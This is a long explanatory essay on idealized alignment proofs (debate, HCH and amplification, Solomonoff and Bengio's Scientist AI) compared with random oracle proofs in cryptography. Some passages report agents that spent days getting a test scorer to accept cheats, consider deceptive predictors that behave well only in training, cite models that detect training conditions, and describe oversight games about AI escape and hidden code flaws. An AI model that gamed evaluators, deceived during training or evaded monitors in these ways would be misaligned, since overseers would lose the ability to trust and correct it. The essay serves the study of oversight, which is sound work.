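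In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong on some limited set of questions. Chen and colleagues partly answer this for a single prover by using robust computations, whose output stays the same when a small share of answers are wrong. If that share is 1 per cent, people can misjudge half a per cent of the questions and the prover can falsify another half a per cent without changing the result. The random checks also prevent the prover from choosing which questions the judge sees. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority of several people's answers. When three people each err 10 per cent of the time, their majority errs 2.8 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but still 10 per cent if they share the same misconception.

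## Unlimited amplification of a human overseer

In debate, two AI systems narrow a question until a person can judge it. Amplification instead makes the person more capable by letting them delegate. Its theory also starts from an idealized person who can delegate without limit.

### A person who consults copies of himself

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in January 2016), Paul Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. When Hugh consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", and thought it was the best precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgement.

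Suppose someone asks Hugh whether a mathematical conjecture is true. He sees that three lemmas would settle it and asks the machine about each. Each copy proves his lemma if he can, and otherwise splits it again. The process ends only if the questions keep getting simpler. If Hugh always passes his question on unchanged and repeats the reply, no copy reasons about the question, and "yes" and "no" both fit the definition. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique answer in such cases. A random oracle avoids this problem because its definition specifies how it responds to every input.

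A reader asked Christiano what HCH could do with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day for each person's work. That tree has about 1.1 billion people, who work a combined three million years. Christiano's rough guess was that it could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, though he added that most people are less optimistic. The reader doubted this because one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

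### What the tree can compute

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger asked which problems HCH can solve, as Irving and colleagues had done for debate. He assumed that the person can solve any polynomial-time problem but nothing harder, and that training has made the model optimal.

A small formula shows where the power comes from. Suppose Hugh must check the claim that there is an x such that for every y there is a z for which "x or y" is true and z differs from y, where each variable is true or false. He asks the machine about the rest of the formula twice, once with x true and once with x false, and answers yes if either reply is yes. The copies who handle y answer yes only if both replies are yes, and the copies who handle z need only one yes. Copies with no variables left check the formula directly.

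If x is true, z can always take the opposite value to y, so the reply is yes. If x is false, the copy who receives a false y finds no z that works, so the reply is no. Hugh therefore answers yes. The tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 people. With 100 variables it has about 2^101 people, but each of them still reads one formula, asks at most two questions and combines the replies. Evaluating such formulas is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, so HCH can solve at least the problems in that class.

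In Hubinger's own proof, the copies imitate a computer. Each copy receives the full contents of the computer's memory, carries out one step and passes the result on. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, he gave each copy a narrower question, such as which symbol a certain memory cell holds after step i. The copy answers by asking other copies about step i − 1. Step and cell numbers stay short even when there are exponentially many steps, so HCH can solve every problem solvable in exponential time.

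Strong HCH removes the limit on message size and lets messages contain pointers, which are short labels for texts or copies that the recipient can consult when needed. No copy then has to read the whole memory. Hubinger proved that strong HCH can solve every problem a computer can decide, however long it takes. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains that a pointer to a copy lets Hugh send follow-up questions, or return to an earlier state of the copy and ask something else. The reduction for Schnorr's scheme rewinds an attacker's program in the same way, which is impossible with a real person.

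One commenter on Hubinger's post objected that no physical machine can solve problems beyond polynomial time. If so, nobody can build the optimal models, and arguments about them do not show that the models people do build are safe. Another replied that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, and that a training method with a proof of convergence deserves more trust than one without. He also thought "polynomial time" described people poorly, since they can solve small instances of hard logic problems but cannot multiply a trillion numbers.

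### Amplify, imitate, repeat

Nobody can build HCH, so Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a practical stand-in called iterated amplification. It trains a model X with the help of a person H:

1. H receives a question and breaks it into subquestions.
2. Copies of X answer the subquestions, and H combines their answers.
3. X learns to predict H's final answer directly from the question.
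4. The process repeats with the improved X.

X's answers are useless at first, so H answers only what a person can manage alone. Once X has learned H's answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. Each round in effect adds a level to the tree. X itself answers in one go and may solve the problem in a completely different way from H. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers.

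Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy tasks. One was to find where an item ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times. To find its position after 32 shuffles, H asks X for its position after 16, and then asks where an item in that position ends up after 16 more. A model that can handle 16 shuffles can therefore help train one that handles 32.

The method learned all five tasks almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But H was a hand-written program, and its basic questions about the shuffle, such as where one application sends an item, always got correct answers. The experiments therefore did not test whether people can split up real tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged.

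Later experiments have mostly tested a single step of oversight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites 2024 work in which weak models could train stronger ones or judge their answers in some settings but not in others. Christiano has described splitting up tasks as part of the default approach at the major AI laboratories. He also thought it unlikely that debate or amplification would scale indefinitely without major new ideas, partly because of obfuscated arguments, though he saw little sign yet that such arguments were a practical problem for modestly superhuman systems.

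### Whether thinking splits into short pieces

Amplification works only if a person with several copies of X does better than one copy alone. The reader who doubted the general relativity guess suggested that some kinds of understanding may take months to build up in one person's mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected more broadly that he saw no single way of filling in the details that would make the whole scheme work, because Christiano's answers to some difficulties seemed to make others worse.

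Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a task doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies do only 10 per cent better than one, X still has something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, and they lack the conflicting interests that hamper human organisations, which still often outperform individuals. For example, H could choose between two transit systems by having copies estimate costs, forecast passenger numbers and look for risks, then weighing the results. This makes the assumption plausible for planning and review, but less so for work that depends on a new concept, which the toy tasks did not test.

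### How errors add up

Suppose a tree of people has three levels of delegation, and each person who delegates asks ten others one subquestion each. The tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 people. If each errs 0.1 per cent of the time, independently, and any error spoils the final answer, the probability of a wrong answer is 1 − 0.999^1,111, or about 67 per cent.

Redundancy greatly reduces the risk of failure if errors are independent. If three copies do each job and the majority decides, a job goes wrong only when at least two err, which has a probability of about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. The whole tree then fails about 0.3 per cent of the time. But copies of one person or one model tend to make the same mistakes. If one error in ten is common to all three copies, the tree fails about 11 per cent of the time. If all errors are, it fails 67 per cent of the time, as it does without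 redundancy. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same issue for combinations of safety techniques, which protect much better if the techniques fail independently.

In 2016 Christiano proposed reducing the failure rate through a form of voting called reliability amplification. Three copies discuss a question, propose an answer each, and vote. He was mainly concerned with copies that act against the user, and pointed out several ways in which voting is harder here than when a computer repeats a calculation. A question may have many good answers, so the sound copies must agree on one. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the sound copies can't recognise each other's answers as good, voting never brings the failure rate below 1 per cent. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others may also sway the vote.

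Voting can offset the errors that amplification adds only if the starting error rate is low enough. Suppose a team consists of H and ten copies of X, and an error by any of the eleven can spoil the answer. If each member has a 0.1 per cent error rate, the team fails 1.1 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among three independent teams fails about 0.04 per cent of the time. Training X on the result makes it more reliable. If each member starts with a 1 per cent error rate, the vote fails about 3 per cent of the time, and each further round increases the error rate. The break-even rate in this example is about 0.29 per cent, and even below it X can improve only as far as its training allows.

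### Inputs that mislead every copy

Voting doesn't help against a question that misleads everyone who reads it, and some arguments, threats or tricks would mislead Hugh and therefore all his copies. A misleading message can also spread up the tree. A copy near the bottom might return a claim that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something. If the claim is persuasive enough, each reader passes it up, whether or not it is true. In the tree with 1.1 billion people, something that happens to one person in a million happens about 1,100 times. The reader who asked about ten levels also pointed out that HCH might settle on a message that persuades everyone who receives it to repeat it. Christiano replied that someone would have to do the work of ruling out such solutions.

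Christiano's proposal for this problem, security amplification, splits the input so that no copy sees all of it. To interpret a sentence, one copy might work with a list of words it has not read, while other copies each look at one word and answer questions about it. *Universality and security amplification* argues that this could make attacks steadily harder. Suppose the simplest input that misleads one copy has complexity k. If a group always splits inputs of complexity k or more into simpler pieces, every piece is safe, so an attack on the group must be more complex than k. A group made of such groups would be even harder to attack.

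The proof for Merkle and Damgård's method has a similar structure, showing that any collision in the hash function yields a collision in the compression function. Cryptographers can state exactly what a block and a collision are, but Christiano still needed a suitable definition of complexity. He also needed arguments that inputs can always be split, that the simplest inputs are safe, and that a group of well-behaved copies behaves well. He later concluded that the specific method he had proposed for splitting inputs could not work on its own.

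### What imitation can lose

Even if the amplified team is trustworthy, X only learns to imitate its answers, and no composition theorem guarantees that X can replace the team. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, therefore assesses outer alignment (whether the training goal is the right one) separately from inner alignment (whether the trained model adopts that goal). His complexity results assume an optimal model, so they do not address inner alignment.

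X might match the team on ordinary questions but fail on unusual ones, and the next team would then rely on it. To address this, Christiano proposes alternating amplification with steps that restore reliability and security. He accepts that security amplification removes only the weaknesses X inherits from people, and that weaknesses introduced by training need a separate remedy.

### Measurements of nested oversight

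In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed. In the chain, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. They rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games in eleven, and measured general ability by scores from a public ranking of chatbots.

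They fitted curves to the results, relating general ability to skill in each role. They then calculated the chance that every step of a chain succeeds when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer and the chain has the best number of steps.

| Game | Overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
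| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The chances fall further with stronger final models. Debate did best because stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers more often wrote flawed programs that still passed the ordinary tests, though they didn't hide the flaws any better.

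Adding steps makes each one easier but adds another chance of failure. In one theoretical case from Engels and colleagues, the gap in general ability is 500 points, and an overseer has a 200-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability. By their formula, oversight succeeds about 15 per cent of the time with one step, 18 per cent with two, 16 per cent with three and about 3 per cent with ten. Even when the steps are very small, the overseer loses about one game in four, so an endless chain is certain to fail.

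These percentages are extrapolations, since Engels and colleagues did not train a chain of models to oversee one another. The games are also simplified; for example, the inserted flaws are often obvious to people, and the debaters never cooperate to deceive the judge. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer systems have since far surpassed. In May 2026 *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* still cited these measurements as the study of how oversight scales. Engels and colleagues compare their aims with the safety standards for aircraft, which in the United States must have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight. Even the estimate for debate implies failure almost half the time.

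## Ideal predictors

Debate and amplification idealize the person who judges an AI system, while other proposals idealize the system itself. The system would only make forecasts, which people would use to make decisions or to check what other AI systems do. The theory behind these proposals starts from Solomonoff induction, a method Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 for predicting any sequence of data.

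### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's predictor starts with every possible program. It gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^-n, the probability of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. It then discards every program whose output doesn't match the data so far and forecasts the next bit from the weights of the rest.

Suppose there were only three programs. A 3-bit program prints only zeros, a 4-bit program alternates 0 and 1, and a 6-bit program repeats 0, 0, 1. The data 0, 0 rule out the alternating program. The other two have weights of 2^-3 = 1/8 and 2^-6 = 1/64, so the predicted probability that the next bit is 0 is 8/9.

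Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the method learns quickly. Suppose the data come from a process that a computer can simulate, possibly with random choices, and the shortest description of that process takes k bits. The mixture gives this process a weight of about 2^-k, so it assigns any data at least about 2^-k times the probability that the true process does. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds the true process's by at most about k·ln 2. The expected excess is the sum of the expected excesses at each step, and each of those is at least twice the expected squared difference between the two forecasts. The total expected squared difference is therefore at most about (ln 2 / 2)·k. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) states the same bound as minus half the logarithm of the true process's weight.

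For a process of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347. A forecast that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so errors of that size occur at most about 34,700 times on average, however long the sequence is.

The guarantee is weaker when only part of the data follows a rule. If someone tosses a coin and writes each result twice, as in 00 11 00, only the second bit of each pair is predictable. The predictor's errors on such bits shrink towards zero, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) prove in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that for some rules the sum of the errors is infinite. The sum of their squares is finite, but the bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the rule's program, whereas in Solomonoff's theorem each extra bit of program length adds only about 0.35 to the bound.

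Nobody can run Solomonoff prediction exactly, because it requires knowing which programs will eventually print the observed data, and no algorithm can work that out for every program. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that an algorithm can converge to the right forecast in the limit, but need not get closer at each step. Someone who stops the algorithm early cannot tell how far off its forecast is.

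*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes an efficient version of the ideal predictor for processes that run within a time limit. It assumes that a fast method can estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string in limited time. Modern cryptography requires that no such method exist, because it could distinguish the output of a pseudorandom generator, which has a short, fast program, from a truly random string, which almost never does.

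### From predictor to agent

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, turns the predictor into an agent. At each step it acts, then receives an observation and a reward. It uses a mixture of all computable environments to forecast the results of each course of action, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI is even further from being computable than the predictor. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no algorithm converges to AIXI's choices, although one does converge to the choices of a version that accepts slightly less than the maximum expected reward.

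### Asking a predictor about a useful situation

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines how to get useful work from a predictor without making it an agent. A language model predicts how a text continues, so a user can describe a situation in which a useful text would exist and ask for that text. For example, the user could describe a world where researchers have spent decades on a safety problem and ask for their report.

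The predictor's output may be what a hostile AI would write, because the predictor allows for every way the text might have come about. Suppose it gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that people would write a report as good as the one described, and 1 in 10,000 that a hostile AI would. The probability that the AI wrote the report is then about 9 per cent. If the user asks for a report so good that the probability of people writing it is only 1 in a million, while the AI's figure stays the same, the probability that the AI wrote it rises to 99 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Hubinger and co-authors make the general point that asking for more means conditioning on something less likely, which raises the risk. They think the approach works best if the predictor gives a probability well below 50 per cent that a hostile superintelligent AI already exists.

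### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed a predictor called the Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). To keep it from developing goals, they suggest training it on an objective that does not depend on its interactions with the world, or asking it only about hypothetical situations. One planned use is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI system's action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

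*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) later gave the safety argument. Its predictor is trained to match a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a prior on a fixed set of data. The prior covers causal models of the world and could, like Solomonoff's, favour short descriptions. Most text enters the data as a record that someone made a claim, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Training never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause after release.

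With enough computation, the predictor converges to the posterior on statements that someone could in principle observe. Real training stops earlier, so the paper also bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even with its guardrail in place. This probability is at most C·R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others, and C is the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

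Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. Both claims are assumptions of the theorem. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build the system, reports in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the team has proposed experiments to test them.

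The bound also measures harm using the posterior's own estimates. Bengio and colleagues do not claim that the data are enough for the posterior to recognise every hazard, and they leave out misuse and honest mistakes. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends combining the Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.

The design rules out starting from an existing language model, so LawZero has to train the predictor from scratch. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources for training and evaluating its core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

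### Priors that trap an agent

The length of a program depends on the programming language, which theorists call the universal machine. The choice of language matters little for Solomonoff's predictor, because an interpreter lets programs written in one language run in another. A 1,000-bit interpreter adds at most about 347 to the error bound.

AIXI is not protected against a bad choice of prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" that can make AIXI follow any computable policy, even a nearly useless one.

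1. Choose a policy, such as never moving, and a small number ε.
2. Define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once it deviates.
3. Give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the prior is still universal.
4. While the agent follows the policy, both parts predict the same observations, so no evidence changes their relative weights.
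5. Deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), so the agent never deviates as long as the policy promises more than ε.

If ε is 0.01, the agent assigns a probability of about 99 per cent to losing all future reward if it moves. If it expects an average reward of 0.02 from standing still, it stands still, even if moving would earn 1 at every step. Solomonoff's predictor cannot get stuck like this because it sees the next bit regardless of its prediction, while AIXI learns only about the actions it takes.

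Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from acting at all. The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Exploring corrects an agent's false belief that an action is harmful, but if some actions do cause irreversible harm, an exploring agent will sometimes take them.

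### Hypotheses that predict well in order to mislead

In 2016 Christiano argued that the universal prior might be dangerous even for a pure predictor. Mark Xu sets out the argument at greater length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The mixture includes simulations of whole universes with short descriptions, and intelligent life might develop in some of them.
2. The inhabitants might work out that people elsewhere base important decisions on the universal prior, and might want to influence those decisions.
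3. They could pick a place in their universe that a short program would read out, and write there the data that the predictor is observing.
4. The program that simulates their universe and reads that place then predicts as well as the correct explanation, so it keeps its weight.
5. At an important moment they write something else, and the forecast changes to suit them.

The correct explanation has to specify both the laws of our universe and the location of the camera that records the data. If it took 20 more bits than the misleading program, the misleading program would have about a million times the weight.

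Solomonoff's theorem does not rule this out. A bound of 347 allows more than 300 confident forecasts that are completely wrong, and it does not limit when they occur. A program loses its weight after misleading the predictor, but another program may then do the same.

Critics answer that the inhabitants would not know which place a program reads, so they would have to spread their guesses over too many places to have much effect. Defenders reply that the inhabitants can choose whichever place is simplest to describe and concentrate on the decisions that matter most. The answer depends on program lengths that nobody can calculate.

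Another objection, discussed in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the inhabitants would have to understand the predictor well enough to control it, although the predictor does enough computation to simulate them and everything else in the mixture. A reply in the same discussion is that a misleading hypothesis must use a more efficient algorithm than the predictor, but algorithms for the same task often differ greatly in efficiency.

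The argument also bears on the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues expect that mechanisms able to sustain a harmful plan make up a small part of all possible models. But the data rule out nearly all models, so the risk depends on the share of these mechanisms among the models that remain. The safety argument also assumes that the exact posterior would be safe behind its guardrail, which Christiano's argument calls into question.

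### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose an accident on a road this week is 80 per cent likely if the road stays open and 5 per cent likely if the authorities close it, and they close it whenever the published forecast is 50 per cent or more. No published forecast can then be accurate, because a forecast of 50 per cent or more makes the probability 5 per cent, and a lower forecast makes it 80 per cent.

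*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a general version, using the same kind of self-reference as the uninstantiable schemes in cryptography. For any algorithm that labels agents safe or unsafe, it constructs an agent that runs the algorithm on itself and then behaves contrary to the label. The agent needs enough computing power to run the algorithm, whereas the road authorities only have to read the forecast.

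Solomonoff's theorem does not help, because it assumes that a computable process generates the data. A world that reacts to an uncomputable predictor need not be computable, so the mixture may not contain the true hypothesis.

Bengio and colleagues have the predictor estimate what would happen if the system announced a given figure, which is a question with a definite answer. Separate code then chooses which figure to announce. If several would come true, the code uses explicit criteria that people can audit, and if none would, it can pick one that comes close. In the road example, the closest whole-number forecast is 49 per cent, which is 31 points too low and keeps the road open, so the criteria need to cover more than accuracy. Asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, a kind of hypothetical question proposed in 2025, gives 80 per cent, which the authorities could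 act on.

When many different forecasts would each come true if made, an accurate predictor could steer the world by choosing among them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves left or right at random, where the forecast sets the odds within a certain range. Their condition on training, consequence-invariance, requires the procedure to treat equally likely futures alike. A predictor that meets the same condition cannot pull the number towards a target on one side more strongly than towards its mirror image on the other, but it can still pull the number towards the centre.

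### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an ideal predictor that no program can contradict in this way. It answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. When asked whether a program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, it says yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, and it may answer at random if the two are equal. It resembles the random oracle only in being a black box.

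A program can ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle said yes 70 per cent of the time, the program would output 1 only 30 per cent of the time, so the oracle should have said no. But if the oracle says yes exactly half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

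Agents that consult a reflective oracle can reason about one another as ordinary parts of the world, which gives a foundation for game theory. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), algorithms can converge to some reflective oracles in the limit, but the assumption that all the agents share the same one is hard to justify. The oracle's random answers also have to be unpredictable, because an agent that knew the random seed of a real predictor could contradict its predictions.

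### Which problems reach trained networks

Forecasts that change the world are a problem for any system whose forecasts people act on. Dogmatic priors affect only systems that learn from their own actions, so a predictor trained on fixed data avoids them. An agent trained by trial and error may give up on an action after one bad result and never find out that it usually works.

A network has no explicit prior, but its design and training favour some explanations over others. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano calls this implicit prior "wrong". He says it makes networks need more data and generalise in ways people would not endorse, and considers it an alignment problem.

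The original malign prior argument requires simulations of whole universes, which no current network could run. A related possibility is a deceptive network that predicts well during training only because doing so serves some other goal. Hubinger and co-authors list such a predictor among the risks of their approach. Whether training produces one depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies that favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *how likely are malign priors over objectives* cautions that researchers understand these biases poorly.

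To deceive in this way, a network would have to recognise when it is in training. In a study published by LawZero, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activations of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could tell which sentence the disturbance had affected, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish dropout, which switches off some activations and is common in training, from random noise, which developers sometimes add when running a finished model. One model, Qwen3-32B, showed some ability to do this without examples. Fornasiere and colleagues discuss whether such cues could let a model recognise that it is in training, whatever data it receives.

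## What idealized alignment proofs share with random oracle proofs

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, which presents doubly-efficient debate, aims, "as with cryptography", for guarantees that follow from clear assumptions and still fit how AI systems behave in practice.

*How to safely use an optimizer* applies a hash function to the outputs of a powerful optimizer. The optimizer returns some output good enough for the user's goal, but a few such outputs may be dangerous. The user picks the hash function at random and accepts only outputs in the small subset it selects. Suppose the subset holds one output in 10,000, and a million harmless outputs and ten dangerous ones would meet the goal. The subset then contains about 100 of the harmless outputs, and the chance that it contains a dangerous one is about 0.1 per cent. The method requires dangerous outputs to be rare. If the optimizer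 could turn one of them into a million variants by changing punctuation, about 100 variants would be in the subset.

Neither work compares the ideal parts of the two fields side by side. The table's comparison is an inference from the two literatures, as are the similarities and differences that follow, except where the text attributes them to someone.

| Ideal part | What the proof assumes | What replaces it | Known gaps | How people test the replacement |
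|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random oracle | A fresh random answer to each new input, and no code | A hash function such as SHA-256 | Length extension; attacks that feed the function's code to another tool | Public cryptanalysis; indifferentiability proofs for the way it joins blocks |
| Generic group | Random labels that show only whether two elements are equal | An elliptic curve, or numbers modulo a prime | Index calculus; anomalous curves; the shared coordinate of R and −R | Public attempts to compute discrete logarithms; checks for weak curves |
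| Ideal judge | Correct answers to simple questions | A person, or a model that predicts people's answers | Errors that follow a pattern, which debaters can exploit | Trial debates on questions with known answers |
| HCH | Endless delegation to copies of one person | A model that imitates a person with a few assistants | Errors that all copies share; messages that persuade every reader; poor imitation on unusual questions | Toy tasks; measurements of one step of oversight |
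| Ideal predictor | Forecasts from an exact Bayesian calculation | A trained neural network | Limited computation; forecasts that change events; unknown effects of training | Experiments that LawZero has proposed |

### What carries over from the ideal case

In cryptography, an attack that works with a random oracle nearly always works with a real hash function, but a security proof that assumes a random oracle may not hold for a real one. Debate has the same asymmetry. If a dishonest debater can beat a judge who answers every question correctly, a judge who sometimes errs will rarely do better. Obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can locate, work even against a perfect judge, so better judges would not have helped and researchers had to change the protocol. Developers should drop or repair any protocol that fails with ideal parts before they train a system with it.

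This applies to attacks, not to missing proofs. No single-prover proof can cover every computation that consults an oracle, but Chen and colleagues found a large class of these computations for which one prover is enough.

A lower bound on communication can carry over too. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI, who start with different beliefs about M objectives, such as how honest or how harmful an answer is. Each objective gives every possible situation a score between 0 and 1. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, any two agents' expected scores for each objective differ by at most ε. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and some starting beliefs, every protocol needs at least on the order of M·N²·log(1/ε) bits.

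With ten agents and ε = 0.01, that is about 660 bits for one objective and 660,000 for a thousand, times a constant. These are small numbers for a computer. The number of bits becomes prohibitive only when there are an enormous number of objectives, such as one for every situation. Nayebi concludes that nobody can encode all human values at once and that people should agree on a short list.

His agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and communicate without errors, and he argues that real agents can only find agreement harder. The inference works because this idealization only adds abilities. An agent with unlimited computing power can run any program that a limited one can. In Maurer's version of the generic group model, however, parties cannot hash a group element, which real parties can do. That is why signatures are impossible in that model but easy to build in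 practice. Before applying an impossibility proof to real systems, one therefore has to ask whether the ideal parties can do everything the real ones can.

Some of Nayebi's other bounds fail this test. One concerns agents with limited computing power who learn about each other only by drawing samples. If two agents' beliefs differ by a small amount ν, they may need about 1/ν samples before the conversation starts. Nayebi infers that in a large enough space of situations, some reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted) is inevitable, and that overseers should concentrate on the situations where errors do the most harm. But the theorem treats the agents as black boxes, so it doesn't apply to an overseer who can inspect a model's internal workings, just as Shoup's bound for generic groups doesn't apply to an attacker who uses index calculus.

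Nayebi also estimates that two limited agents could need a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits to agree loosely on one objective while appearing to reason perfectly. That figure comes from an upper bound for his own algorithm, so it shows that this algorithm is impractical, but a better one might exist.

### Attacks that study the evaluator

A random oracle proof rules out only generic attacks. The attack on GKR was not generic, because the prover built the hash function's code into the statement it was proving. A human judge has no code to copy, but a system that learns how its evaluator works can similarly exploit it by choosing cases where the evaluator fails. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found that OpenAI's agents had spent days trying to get a test's scorer to accept cheats (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation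 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

In both fields, the proof treats a failure as rare because it averages over inputs that were not chosen to exploit the evaluator. The pairs (s, f_s(s)) that defeat every hash function are vanishingly rare for a random oracle, but an attacker who holds the seed s of a real hash function f_s finds one immediately. Similarly, a judge who rarely errs on ordinary questions may err on most of the questions a skilled liar selects.

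### How overseers differ from hash functions

SHA-256 differs from a random oracle in its structure, but it returns the same digest for the same input on every machine. A signature scheme proved with an ideal hash function therefore still accepts every honest signature when it uses a real one. A debate, however, can go wrong without any attack, because a tired or confused judge may reject an honest argument.

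Cryptographers can also justify part of the replacement with a proof. An indifferentiability proof shows that a method of joining blocks is safe in a large class of schemes if the compression function inside it is ideal. The definition of indifferentiability needs an exact description of the ideal object, which exists for a random oracle but not for good judgement. No theorem shows that a person or team can stand in for an ideal judge across a class of protocols.

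Hash functions have also faced decades of public attack. Anyone can read the specification and look for a collision, and anyone can check a claimed one by computing two digests. Cryptanalysts can therefore report how many steps of SHA-256 they can attack. A judge's error is much harder to confirm, especially on the questions people need help with. The experimental evidence is also thin. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* recalls that Google DeepMind tried debate on closed-book questions, with a weaker language model as the judge, and got no positive results.

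Training makes the problem worse because it rewards whatever wins, so it searches for weaknesses in the particular judge in use even if nobody intends it to. Breaking SHA-256, by contrast, takes someone who sets out to do it and finds a method. Cryptographers can protect a scheme against some attacks by fixing the scheme first and then drawing the hash function at random from a family. Developers can also pick judges at random, but this helps less because people share many of their biases.

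For the same reason, a judge who turns out to be unreliable is hard to replace. When cryptanalysts broke MD5, designers could switch to a better function and keep their schemes. But a new judge may well share the old one's blind spots, and a model that has learned from bad judgements keeps what it has learned until someone retrains it.

A signature scheme has to withstand every attacker for as long as its signatures matter. An AI developer has an easier task in one respect, because they can watch the system at work, correct it and limit what it can do.

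### A literal premise or an analogy

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger's 2020 post, assumes that a person can solve every polynomial-time problem and nothing harder. One commenter read this literally. Another answered that the literal reading is absurd, because if no physical machine can solve anything harder either, no machine can ever solve a problem that people can't. He took the assumption as an analogy and cited the original debate paper, in which Irving and colleagues replaced "fuzzy humans" with a polynomial-time algorithm to gain intuition. The first commenter replied that Hubinger never describes the post as an analogy. A third pointed out that a laptop can solve small instances of problems outside polynomial time, because the class describes how running time grows with the size of a problem.

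Hubinger replied that he had assumed what he needed for the proofs. He thought it reasonable to read them as something like analogies, which give an idea of how powerful each proposal is in theory. He agreed that arguments about optimal models don't necessarily apply to real ones. He didn't think this was necessarily bad news for the proposals, but he thought it meant researchers had to find guarantees that hold for non-optimal models.

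The commenter who preferred the analogy also thought that some of these proofs made better analogies than others. In the proof for debate, the players narrow a dispute to one point, which is how a real debate is supposed to reward honesty. In Hubinger's proofs for HCH, people carry out a computer's steps one at a time, and he didn't expect amplification to work like that.

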